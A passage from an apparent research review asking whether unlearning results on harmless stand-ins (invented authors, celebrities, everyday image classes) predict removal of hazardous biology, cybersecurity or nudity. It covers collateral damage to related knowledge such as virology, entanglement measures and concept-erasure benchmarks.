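Results on stand-ins could then be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A method that removes knowledge of invented authors would probably remove less of the specialist knowledge, so that stand-in would be too optimistic. Celebrities could be too pessimistic a stand-in, because a method that fails on them might still work on a detail from a handful of papers. Chen and colleagues found that NPO removed nothing measurable about ten famous people, but this doesn't show that it would fail on obscure virology. The textbook background to a dangerous subject may appear as often as facts about celebrities. One hazardous topic can contain both specialist details and textbook background, and a single stand-in could be too optimistic about one and roughly right about the other.

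The argument that results on invented facts are too optimistic is the stronger of the two, because it agrees with direct comparisons of implanted and pretrained knowledge. Chew and colleagues and Kawakami and colleagues both found pretrained knowledge harder to remove.

There is less support for the claim that unlearning results on celebrities are too pessimistic. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* found that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than common nouns. Facts about celebrities are full of names, dates and titles, while technical knowledge consists largely of descriptions and procedures. A specialist fact could therefore be harder to remove than we would expect from its low frequency, which would offset some or all of the benefit of its rarity.

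Rare knowledge also isn't always fully removed. Maharjan and Liu (*ShadowBench*, 2026) unlearned popular and niche real-world subjects, ranked by measures such as Wikipedia page views, and found that some knowledge survived in both groups.

The inference has two further gaps. Krishnan and colleagues used the middle bucket as their retain set, so they have no results for unlearning facts of middling frequency, where much specialist knowledge may lie. Difficulty might rise steadily with frequency or jump at some point. They also tested only methods that train on answers to particular questions. They didn't test RMU, which seems to disrupt a whole field at once and so may be less affected by the frequency of each fact.

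A stand-in of middling frequency would help with the first gap. *Less Prominent Facts*, a dataset from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), comes close. It has 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, all on five niche historical topics that models have already learned about in pretraining. The answers are specific dates, names or places, so a model is unlikely to get them right by chance. The dataset is probably closer in frequency to specialist science than invented authors or celebrities are, but how close will be unclear until someone counts how often the hazardous facts appear in training data.

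## Entanglement: what else is lost when knowledge is removed

A stand-in could match hazardous knowledge in frequency and still mislead researchers about what else a model loses. As expected, experiments show that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the target, so removing facts about invented authors is a poor guide to what else a model would lose if hazardous biology were removed. Harmless targets also differ so much from one another that the choice of stand-in can decide the result.

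### Damage to the nearest subjects

Li and colleagues looked for side effects of CUT with MMLU, which gives a separate score for each of its 57 subjects.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
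| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| All subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

College biology scores mostly held up, but virology scores fell to about chance in both models. Both models scored slightly lower on virology, which CUT was supposed to preserve, than on the WMDP biology questions it was meant to make them fail. The averages over all subjects hardly reflect this because virology is a small part of the exam.

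Li and colleagues also describe college computer science as retained. That is fair for Zephyr, whose score fell 3 points, but Yi's fell 15. The test has only 100 questions, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. Yi's bigger drops don't necessarily mean that larger models are more fragile, because the researchers tuned the weight on the retain loss separately for each model, settling on 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi.

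Whether the loss of virology counts as damage depends partly on the goal. Rando and colleagues argue that developers can't easily define success when they want to remove knowledge of biological weapons but keep expertise in virology. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that if some questions in a retain test overlap with the material to be removed, successful unlearning should lower the score on that test. They cite RMU, which left Zephyr at 25.9% on virology. But Li and colleagues treat the loss as a failure of precision, and it seems unlikely that nearly everything in an introductory virology exam is too dangerous to keep.

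One proposed response to this loss is to give the public the unlearned model and let approved users, such as virology researchers, use the original. Some of the people who need the knowledge most would then keep access to it. This works only while the company controls access, so it doesn't help if anyone can download the original model's weights.

### Why encyclopedia text leaves the boundary open

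CUT's retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An introductory virology question lies somewhere between these articles and the specialist papers in the forget set, and neither the retain loss nor the forget loss directly controls how unlearning affects it. If the model's activations on the question resemble its activations on the specialist papers, unlearning will probably disrupt its answer too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with Wikitext as the retain set, CUT cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep.

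The WMDP Benchmark describes retain sets that would have marked the boundary between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep more clearly. The biology set sampled general research papers, leaving out the forget set and any paper that matched a list of sensitive keywords. The cybersecurity set covered ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems. But CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Similar text would best protect the neighbouring knowledge, but training on it risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again.

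Removing harmless knowledge also damages related knowledge, but the amount of damage varies greatly. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove law, economics and physics from Zephyr, testing a related subject each time, before they tried RMU on law and economics. The last column below applies the earlier correction for guessing.

| Subject removed | Related subject to keep | Before | After | Share of knowledge lost |
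|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6% | 33.5% | 11% |
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% | 36.8% | 43% |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 32.4% | 84% |

By the same measure, Zephyr lost all of its virology, a third of its computer security and 2% of its college biology when hazardous biology and cybersecurity were removed. A researcher who had tested CUT only on physics would have expected little damage to nearby subjects, which was the better prediction for college biology. Testing it only on law would have led them to expect a lot of damage, which was the better prediction for virology.

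The figures for econometrics and jurisprudence are rough, because each test has little more than 100 questions. The physics result is also less reassuring than it looks, because Zephyr's mathematics score was not far above chance to begin with and so could not fall much. Removing a stand-in can appear to do little damage to related subjects simply because the model knew little about them.

### A proof that removal must cost something

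Chew and colleagues try to show mathematically why removing pretrained knowledge should damage a model's other knowledge more than removing implanted knowledge does. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the original model. A score $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measures how well a model with weights $\theta$ knows the target, and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measures how well it knows other things it should retain. Unlearning succeeds if the target score falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below. The retention cost is the drop in the held-out score from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$.

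Implanting knowledge with an extra round of training moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, and subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model. That model never knew the implanted facts, so it meets the threshold, and none of its original knowledge is lost.

For pretrained knowledge, the original model is above the threshold by

$$\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau > 0$$

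so the weights have to move somewhere new. The proof makes three assumptions about a region around $\theta_0$:

1. The target score can't change too quickly. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes it by at most $Kd$, so removing the target requires a distance of at least $\gamma/K$.
2. The original model is close to its best on the held-out knowledge. The slope of the held-out score at $\theta_0$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$, so a move of distance $d$ can gain at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ from this slope.
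3. Every move also carries a penalty. Whatever its direction, it leaves the held-out score at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what the slope alone would predict, where $\mu$ is a positive number.

Together, the second and third assumptions make the retention cost of a move at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. The penalty grows with the square of the distance and the possible gain only in proportion to it, so the penalty wins once the weights have moved far enough. Chew and colleagues require $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$, which guarantees that the distance needed for forgetting is far enough. Putting in the shortest permitted distance, $\gamma/K$, gives

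$$s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u) \;\geq\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0$$

where $\theta_u$ stands for the weights after unlearning.

Suppose that $\mu = 4$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.2$. The side condition holds because 0.2 is less than 1. The weights must move by at least 0.5, so the penalty is at least 0.5. The possible gain is at most 0.1, so the retention cost is at least 0.4. If the target score had to fall twice as far, the minimum retention cost would rise to 1.8, which is 4.5 times as much. These values are illustrative, since Chew and colleagues don't estimate the constants for a real model.

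The bound depends mostly on the third assumption. Chew and colleagues say this assumption expresses the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They call the assumption strong and describe the bound as a conditional result, not a universal guarantee.

The assumption may be too strong to hold literally. It rules out any sizeable change to the weights that leaves the held-out knowledge intact, and large networks usually allow such changes. In many networks, for example, scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. One could restrict the assumption to changes that remove the target, but that would reduce it to the claim that removing the target damages other knowledge.

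The bound also can't explain why unlearning damaged virology but not college biology. The constant $\mu$ measures how sensitive the held-out knowledge is to any change in the weights. The formula doesn't measure how close that knowledge is to the target, which is the most important factor in judging stand-ins. Two targets with the same $\gamma$ and $K$ therefore get the same bound, even if one is a film star and the other is a branch of microbiology.

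The proof for implanted knowledge is sound, but it rules out other losses only when everything the model learned in the extra round of training should be removed. In that case, a developer could use the earlier model and wouldn't need an unlearning method. In TOFU, the extra round teaches the model about the authors it should keep as well as those it should forget, so returning to the earlier weights would lose both. Chew and colleagues' matched experiment on real and invented concepts gives stronger evidence than the proof does that the two kinds of knowledge behave differently.

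### Measuring entanglement

An early attempt to measure entanglement comes from image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues gave each training picture a position $\phi_i$, the list of activations just before the classifier's last layer, and defined an entanglement score:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - m_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}(\phi_j - m_F)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((m_R - m)^2 + (m_F - m)^2\right)}$$

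Here $R$ is the retain set, $F$ is the forget set, $m_R$ and $m_F$ are their average positions, and $m$ is the average position of all the pictures. The top of the fraction measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart their centres are. The score is high when the two sets are widely scattered and have nearly the same centre.

The researchers built three forget sets of 3,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of everyday things. The sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers judged each method by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. They measured the difference between the two models' accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new pictures. They then subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the results, so an unlearned model that matches the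 retrained one on all three scores 1.

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| More training on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse as entanglement rose, but so did the untouched model, which unlearning can't have damaged. Its score fell because it differed more from the retrained model on the highly entangled set. That set also contained more memorised pictures, with an average memorisation score of 0.39 against 0.08 for the least entangled set, so memorisation probably explains some of the decline. The combined score also measures both forgetting and retention, so a drop of 0.1 doesn't mean that retention fell by 10%.

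SalUn and random labelling, which train the model to put forget-set pictures in the wrong category, give clearer evidence of entanglement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that similar pictures in the retain set then get the wrong category too, which would explain why these methods did so badly on the most entangled set. The loss from entanglement depends on the method, since SCRUB lost only 0.024 between the least and most entangled sets, while random labelling lost 0.324.

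A more direct experiment would change only the entanglement in the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) comes close. It notes that earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method, so other differences could have caused their results. The paper instead kept the data and the method fixed and varied the model's training. It found that greater entanglement led to more damage, but cautions that the altered training may also have changed other properties of the model.

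In language models, the damage also depends on how close the retained knowledge is to what is removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how far each retained example lies from the forget set in the model's internal representation, then compares the model's answers before and after unlearning. Answers to the closest examples changed most. The paper proposes training more often on nearby retained examples, which is roughly what Li and colleagues had hoped to do with their biology papers.

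### Losses that standard tests miss

A researcher who tests only knowledge far from the forget set can miss most of the damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless reply.

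The RMU tests used Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology papers. The tests of three other methods used Mistral-7B and 50 harmful exchanges about topics such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched replies.

| Method | Average rating before | Average rating after | Answers rated 1 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
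| LLMU | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |

None of the original models' answers received the lowest rating. NPO's MMLU score didn't fall, yet nearly a third of its answers to harmless questions on related topics became useless. The RMU model could not give a coherent answer to a general question about how virology relates to other sciences. This agrees with the fall in Zephyr's MMLU virology score and shows that the problem also occurs outside multiple-choice tests.

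The test used few questions, 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods. Ko and colleagues also trained the three other models until a classifier found no harmful answers, and stopping earlier might have done less damage. For RMU, however, the test may have missed some of the damage closest to the target. A filter removed any question that the forget texts might help to answer, and the biology papers contain much harmless science. Together, the validity check and this filter left only 105 of the original 1,000 questions.

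In the paper's most striking result, 98.7% of answers received the lowest rating. These were answers to a second set of 75 questions for RMU, which Ko and colleagues found by training another model to search for prompts that make the unlearned model fail. They kept only prompts that had produced the worst possible answers, so a failure rate near 100% mostly shows that the search worked. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into such a failure.

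Repairing the damage was difficult. Further training on the lost questions improved the answers but also brought back some of the harmful content. Ko and colleagues then added the questions they had found to the retain set and unlearned the original model again with LLMU. On the nearby questions, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 6.1 after one round, fell to 2.4 after the second and recovered to 4.7 after the third. In every round, a new search found new failures, so a retain set can preserve answers to the questions in it without preserving answers to all the questions near them.

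### Questions that involve both kinds of knowledge

Most benchmarks test models on the forget set and the retain set separately. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. They argue that it rewards methods for distinguishing the two sets of questions, which is much easier than removing one kind of knowledge from a model that still uses the other.

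TOFU has little entanglement between what should be forgotten and what should be kept. Every question-answer pair contains the author's name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that looks for the forgotten authors' names and replaces any matching answer with a refusal. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retain questions correctly, without changing the model. A similar filter for hazardous biology would block a great deal of medicine, because the same terms appear in both.

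They then put two TOFU questions in one prompt, the first about an author to forget and the second about an author to keep. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model with refusal training tended to refuse both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set prompts, also often refused the whole prompt, though in one example it answered both questions correctly. A model trained with gradient ascent answered the second question about equally well whether it was asked alone or with the first, but its answers were worse to begin with.

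For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each ordinary MMLU question with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in the forget texts. The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance.

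Few people would put a virus name in a mathematics question, so the size of this drop isn't an estimate of everyday damage. But it helps explain how a model can keep its MMLU score and still fail in practice. Most MMLU questions contain none of the vocabulary that RMU disrupts, whereas a doctor's questions might contain it all the time. The damage in practice therefore depends on how often people use the target's vocabulary for harmless purposes, which they almost never do when the target is an invented author.

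Some benchmarks test nearby knowledge. WMDP uses neighbouring MMLU subjects, and RWKU includes questions about people and things closely related to its targets. Thaker and colleagues object that RWKU relies on a clean division between a target and its neighbours that may not exist. They also note that the methods tested on it fail to do well on both the target and its neighbours at once.

*RA$^2$* (2026) comes closer to testing mixed questions. It tests whether a model can still give a harmless answer when the prompt mentions something from the removed field, such as a related name or a citation. It reports that general scores can look intact even when harmless reasoning close to the removed field breaks easily.

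### One concept with two uses

ConceptGuard, the benchmark by Kale and Harris, puts the same concept in both the forget set and the retain set. Its 2,583 pairs cover 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103). Each pair has a harmful answer from a public dataset and a harmless answer about the same concept, written by GPT-5. Kale and Harris trained models on both answers, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones.

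A language model scored answers to harmful questions for harm and answers to harmless questions for usefulness, both from 0 to 1. Kale and Harris call the usefulness score minus the harm score the contextual separation. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. UNDIAL trains a model on its own outputs, adjusted so that the words to forget are less likely.

| Model | Harm | Usefulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
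| Trained on both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | -0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless halves and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless halves only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed nearly all the harm but also most of the usefulness. RMU kept most of the usefulness, with a moderate loss of 0.07 from its starting point, but it left four times as much harm as there was in the model never trained on the harmful answers. About half of the gap in separation between the RMU model and that model comes from remaining harm and half from lower usefulness.

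RMU's separation rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.26 with 3 billion weights to 0.37 with 7 billion and 0.53 with 32 billion. Results on small models may therefore overstate how much other knowledge larger ones lose, at least with RMU. But the largest Qwen model already scored 0.38 before it was trained on any of the benchmark's data, so not all of RMU's score came from better unlearning.

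Some concepts were consistently harder to separate than others, but the order changed with the model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A stand-in that is as entangled as a hazardous topic in one model may therefore not be in another. Chemical synthesis, probably the listed concept closest to the hazards in WMDP, was among the three worst for at least one method on each model.

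ConceptGuard still resembles TOFU in one important way, because the researchers implanted the harmful answers before removing them. It also leaves out the worst hazards, namely bioterrorism and any other concept the researchers considered harmful even to ask about. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a method might separate them partly by style, which would make the task easier than it should be.

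### What a stand-in would need to share

To predict how much useful knowledge a model would lose when it unlearns dangerous knowledge, a stand-in would need to be closely related to other knowledge worth keeping. A specialist branch of a harmless science meets this requirement, but facts about an invented author are closely related to almost nothing worth keeping. The model should also have learned both the branch and the related knowledge in pretraining, since implanted facts tend to be more isolated.

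The results for law and physics suggest that similar subject matter isn't enough to make a good stand-in. Researchers could also compare the stand-in with the hazardous material by measuring how far each set of forget texts lies from the knowledge to be kept, in the model's internal representations. A company could measure the hazardous material privately and publish only the distances. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes an audit that tries to predict damage before any unlearning, using a forget set and the questions that will test other knowledge. If such predictions proved reliable, a developer could compare a stand-in with the real target without unlearning either.

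The method, its settings and the retain set would also have to match. When economics was the removal target, CUT lowered Zephyr's econometrics score by about 9 points and RMU lowered it by about 4. The loss measured with one method is weak evidence about the loss with another, and a retain set of nearby text may give quite different results from one of Wikipedia articles. The tests should include written answers and prompts that mix the target with harmless related topics.

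One stand-in may still not be enough, because some parts of hazardous biology are more entangled with harmless knowledge than others. Li and colleagues expect that developers could remove the history of weapons programmes with little effect on general biology or on research into countermeasures. Laboratory virology is much harder to separate from medicine. Removing a harmless historical topic might predict how much other knowledge is lost with the weapons history, while removing a branch of a laboratory science might predict the loss for virology.

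## Image generators: everyday objects compared with restricted content

Many papers on image generators use one method to erase both a harmless object and content that companies restrict, usually nudity. Such comparisons hardly exist for language models. The results suggest that success with objects is a poor guide to success with restricted content. The method that removes objects best is often not the one that removes nudity best, and researchers using different generators disagree about which is harder to erase.

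### How an object test works

Most research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Its cross-attention layers link words in the prompt to parts of the picture, and many erasure methods change only these layers.

The everyday targets usually come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. The classes are tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. A researcher erases one class from the generator, asks it for pictures of that class, and counts how many a classifier still recognises.

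Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, ran this test on their method, UCE. They presented it as a demonstration with possible uses in "removing harmful symbols and content". UCE replaces a matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ in the cross-attention layers with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

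Here $E$ is the set of concepts to erase, $P$ is the set to preserve, and $c$ is the list of numbers that represents a concept's name inside the model. The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a replacement prompt, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The two sums are a forget loss and a retain loss. A formula gives the best $W$ directly, so the edit takes less than a minute.

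For the object tests, the researchers left $P$ empty to see how much erasing one class would harm the others. They generated 500 pictures per class. Before erasure, the classifier recognised 78.2% of the pictures on average. After erasure, it recognised an average of 2.6% of pictures of the erased class with UCE and 12.6% with ESD-u, an older method that fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. UCE did no measurable harm to the other nine classes, while ESD-u lowered their recognition rate from 78.2% to 63.2%.

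Results varied widely between objects, which the averages do not show. ESD-u left 54.2% of churches recognisable but only 0.4% of French horns. The classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so a low score on that class is weak evidence of erasure.

Gandikota and colleagues also used both methods to erase nudity, and this time ESD-u removed more. It reduced the number of pictures with detected nudity by 64%, compared with 49% for UCE. In the Imagenette test, UCE had reduced recognisable objects by 97% and ESD-u by 84%. Someone who chose between the methods by their Imagenette scores would therefore have picked the one that removed less nudity.

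One likely reason is that ESD-u changes more of the model. It fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention, while UCE changes only how the model responds to particular words. Editing the response to a word should work well for "church" when every test prompt contains it, but less well for nudity if many prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

### What a nudity test measures

The nudity prompts in that experiment came from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to draw one picture per prompt, and three experts labelled the results. Only 15.5% of the pictures contained nudity. An I2P test therefore measures how often nudity turns up in mixed material, and it starts from a much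 lower baseline than an object test, which measures whether the model can still draw something on request.

The share of unsafe pictures depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The same researchers labelled pictures from three other prompt collections for nudity, violence and horror. In one collection, an automatic tool rated every prompt as highly offensive, yet only 23% of the pictures were unsafe. Another collection used templates written to produce unsafe pictures, and 76% of its pictures were unsafe. Across the collections, offensive wording was only weakly related to unsafe pictures, partly because many offensive prompts describe nothing that a model could draw.

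Results also depend on the detector. The most common one, NudeNet, detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score, so the count depends on the cut-off a team chooses. It can't detect violence or horror. After comparing several detectors with the human labels, Chen, Chen and colleagues chose a model that answers questions about a picture, because it was accurate and they could adapt it to a new theme just by changing the question. They argue that benchmarks built around objects and styles don't suit this kind of content. Recognizing everyday objects with an ImageNet classifier is much easier, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a parachute.

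### The same methods on nudity and on churches

The clearest recent comparison uses a different type of generator, Infinity-8B, which first settles the overall content of a picture on a very coarse grid, then adds detail on finer ones. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase nudity, the style of Van Gogh, and churches from this model. VARE, S-VARE and the researchers' own method, also called SACE, were designed for such generators. The others came from work on Stable Diffusion. They include ESD-x, a version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers, and FMN, which fine-tunes the same layers to weaken the model's attention to the concept.

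For the main nudity test, 200 people judged 100 pictures per method. The last column gives the number of sensitive body parts that NudeNet found in pictures generated from the I2P prompts. In every column, lower numbers mean more complete erasure.

| Method | Nudity, human judges | Van Gogh style | Church | Nudity, NudeNet count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 64% | 97% | 282 |
| ESD-x | 7.2% | 48% | 93% | 77 |
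| SACE | 17.5% | 8% | 65% | 71 |
| UCE | 51.7% | 18% | 95% | 233 |
| FMN | 56.2% | 28% | 88% | 327 |
| VARE | 71.0% | 32% | 94% | 126 |
| S-VARE | 80.9% | 46% | 88% | 152 |
| ESD-u | 81.7% | 20% | 98% | 350 |

None of the six existing methods had much effect on churches. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing techniques may succeed on nudity and style but mostly fail on concrete architectural objects. This overstates the success on nudity, because only ESD-x removed most of it and the other five methods left it in more than half of the pictures. But a researcher who had tested ESD-x only on churches would have dismissed the method that removed the most nudity.

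The ranking of methods carries over only weakly from the harmless concepts to nudity. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It is about 0.4 between the human judgements of nudity and the church scores, and close to 0 between nudity and Van Gogh. The two nudity tests agree better with each other, at about 0.7, but can still disagree considerably about a method. For example, the human judges placed FMN in the middle, yet NudeNet found more nudity in FMN's I2P pictures than in those of the untouched model.

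Seven methods are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The church scores of the six existing methods are also within 10 points of one another. If each score came from about 100 pictures, as the human nudity scores did, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, and most of the ranking could be due to chance. The amounts removed are stronger evidence against transfer than the correlations are, since ESD-x cut nudity by 93% but churches by 4%.

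The difficulty of erasing a church depends on the generator as well as the concept. UCE reduced the share of recognisable churches from 73.8% to 8.4% in Stable Diffusion, but only from 97% to 95% in Infinity. Some of the failures may come from how the methods were adapted. Yang and colleagues had to restrict the older methods to the coarsest grid, because otherwise they ruined the pictures, and had to rebuild VARE and S-VARE, whose code was not public. Whatever the cause, a result on a stand-in may not transfer to the same stand-in in another model.

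In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) work mainly with Stable Diffusion and describe nudity as a concept that existing methods still struggle to erase. Their main scores for nudity and churches come from prompts designed to defeat the erasure, so they measure durability more than ordinary removal. Even on those scores, nudity isn't consistently harder to erase than churches. Most of the methods tested on both concepts failed often on both, and SalUn, which retrains the weights most responsible for a concept, held up much better on nudity than on churches.

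*AEGIS* also includes results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose makers had filtered explicit images out of its training data. Several ordinary methods erased nudity a little more effectively from this version than from version 1.4, probably because version 2.1 had learned less of it. Filtering explicit images shouldn't make churches easier to erase. A test on objects could therefore underestimate how well a method works on restricted content that developers have already reduced in the training data, and overestimate how well it works on content they haven't reduced.

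### Why cats are harder to erase than golf balls

Imagenette classes also differ from other everyday objects. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) applied 11 methods to 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were six objects (three from Imagenette and three from CIFAR-10), four artists, four celebrities and four pieces of copyrighted content such as Pikachu.

Their score for direct erasure compares pictures generated from the same prompt before and after erasure. A language model captions each picture, and the score is the similarity of the two captions. The score drops to zero if both the captioning model and a separate detector still find the erased concept. A method therefore scores well only if the concept disappears and the rest of the picture still fits the prompt. MACE and Receler, in the table below, attach small trained components to the model.

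| Object | Source | ESD | MACE | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dog | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Frog | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Tench | Imagenette | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gas pump | Imagenette | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Golf ball | Imagenette | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

All 11 methods scored at least 0.93 on the three Imagenette objects, so these objects don't distinguish strong methods from weak ones. Seven methods scored below 0.5 on cats, seven on dogs and five on frogs. ESD fails completely in the upper half of the table, although it is among the best in the lower half. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that a high Imagenette score doesn't necessarily indicate strong erasure, and recommend testing on harder concepts such as those in CIFAR-10.

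The individual scores are rough. Most of the low ones are multiples of about 0.097, which suggests that each is based on only ten pictures. UCE's success on cats and failure on dogs may be partly luck, or may depend on the replacement concept that a language model suggested for each. The contrast between the two groups of objects is much more reliable because it appears across many methods.

Fuchi and Takagi describe proper nouns as easy to erase and common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" as sometimes difficult. Every method scored at least 0.78 on each of the 12 names. But every method also erased "tench", "gas pump" and "golf ball", which are common nouns, so the type of noun can't be the whole explanation. Golf balls look much alike, while cats vary in colour, pose and setting. Cats also appear far more often in photographs. Either difference could make cats harder to erase, and the experiment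 doesn't separate the two.

Most methods also did worse when a prompt implied the concept without naming it, especially for artistic styles. Fuchi and Takagi did not test nudity. If cats are hard to unlearn because their appearance varies, a cat is probably a better stand-in for nudity than a golf ball, but this is only an inference from results on objects.

### Narrow and broad concepts

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for restricted content. They call a character or a well-known person a narrow concept because a name identifies it precisely. They call "sexual" and "violent" broad concepts because each covers many kinds of scenes that look little alike. They argue that existing methods treat every concept as if a single signal could represent it. In their example for violence, two earlier methods suppress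 bloodshed but not gunfights or riots.

The paper's own method looks for the different forms of a concept. It generates pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept. A separate model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other within each pair. It then groups the differences into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster, which the paper calls a prototype, as an example of what to avoid. When a new prompt resembles a prototype, the method steers the generator away from it. This doesn't change the generator's weights, so it isn't unlearning in the strict sense, but it gives evidence about how the concepts are structured.

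Cai and colleagues used one prototype for an artistic style, two for a character and 16 for a harmful category. Removal of sexual content improved as they raised the number of prototypes from 1 to 16, and shocking content showed a similar pattern. This supports the view that one signal misses much of a broad concept. It is weaker evidence that broad concepts are harder for existing methods, because they measured success differently for characters and styles than for harmful content. Their narrow tests also included no everyday objects, so the results don't show how a church or a cat would compare.

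Restricted categories also differ from one another. For three I2P categories, the next table gives the percentage of pictures that an automatic detector, Q16, flagged as inappropriate. RECE is a later method related to UCE, TRCE is another method that changes the model, and Safree and AdaVD work during generation.

| Method | Sexual | Shocking | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 42.1% | 40.1% |
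| ESD | 16.4% | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| RECE | 8.6% | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Safree | 5.3% | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| AdaVD | 2.7% | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| TRCE | 1.7% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Prototype-guided | 1.7% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

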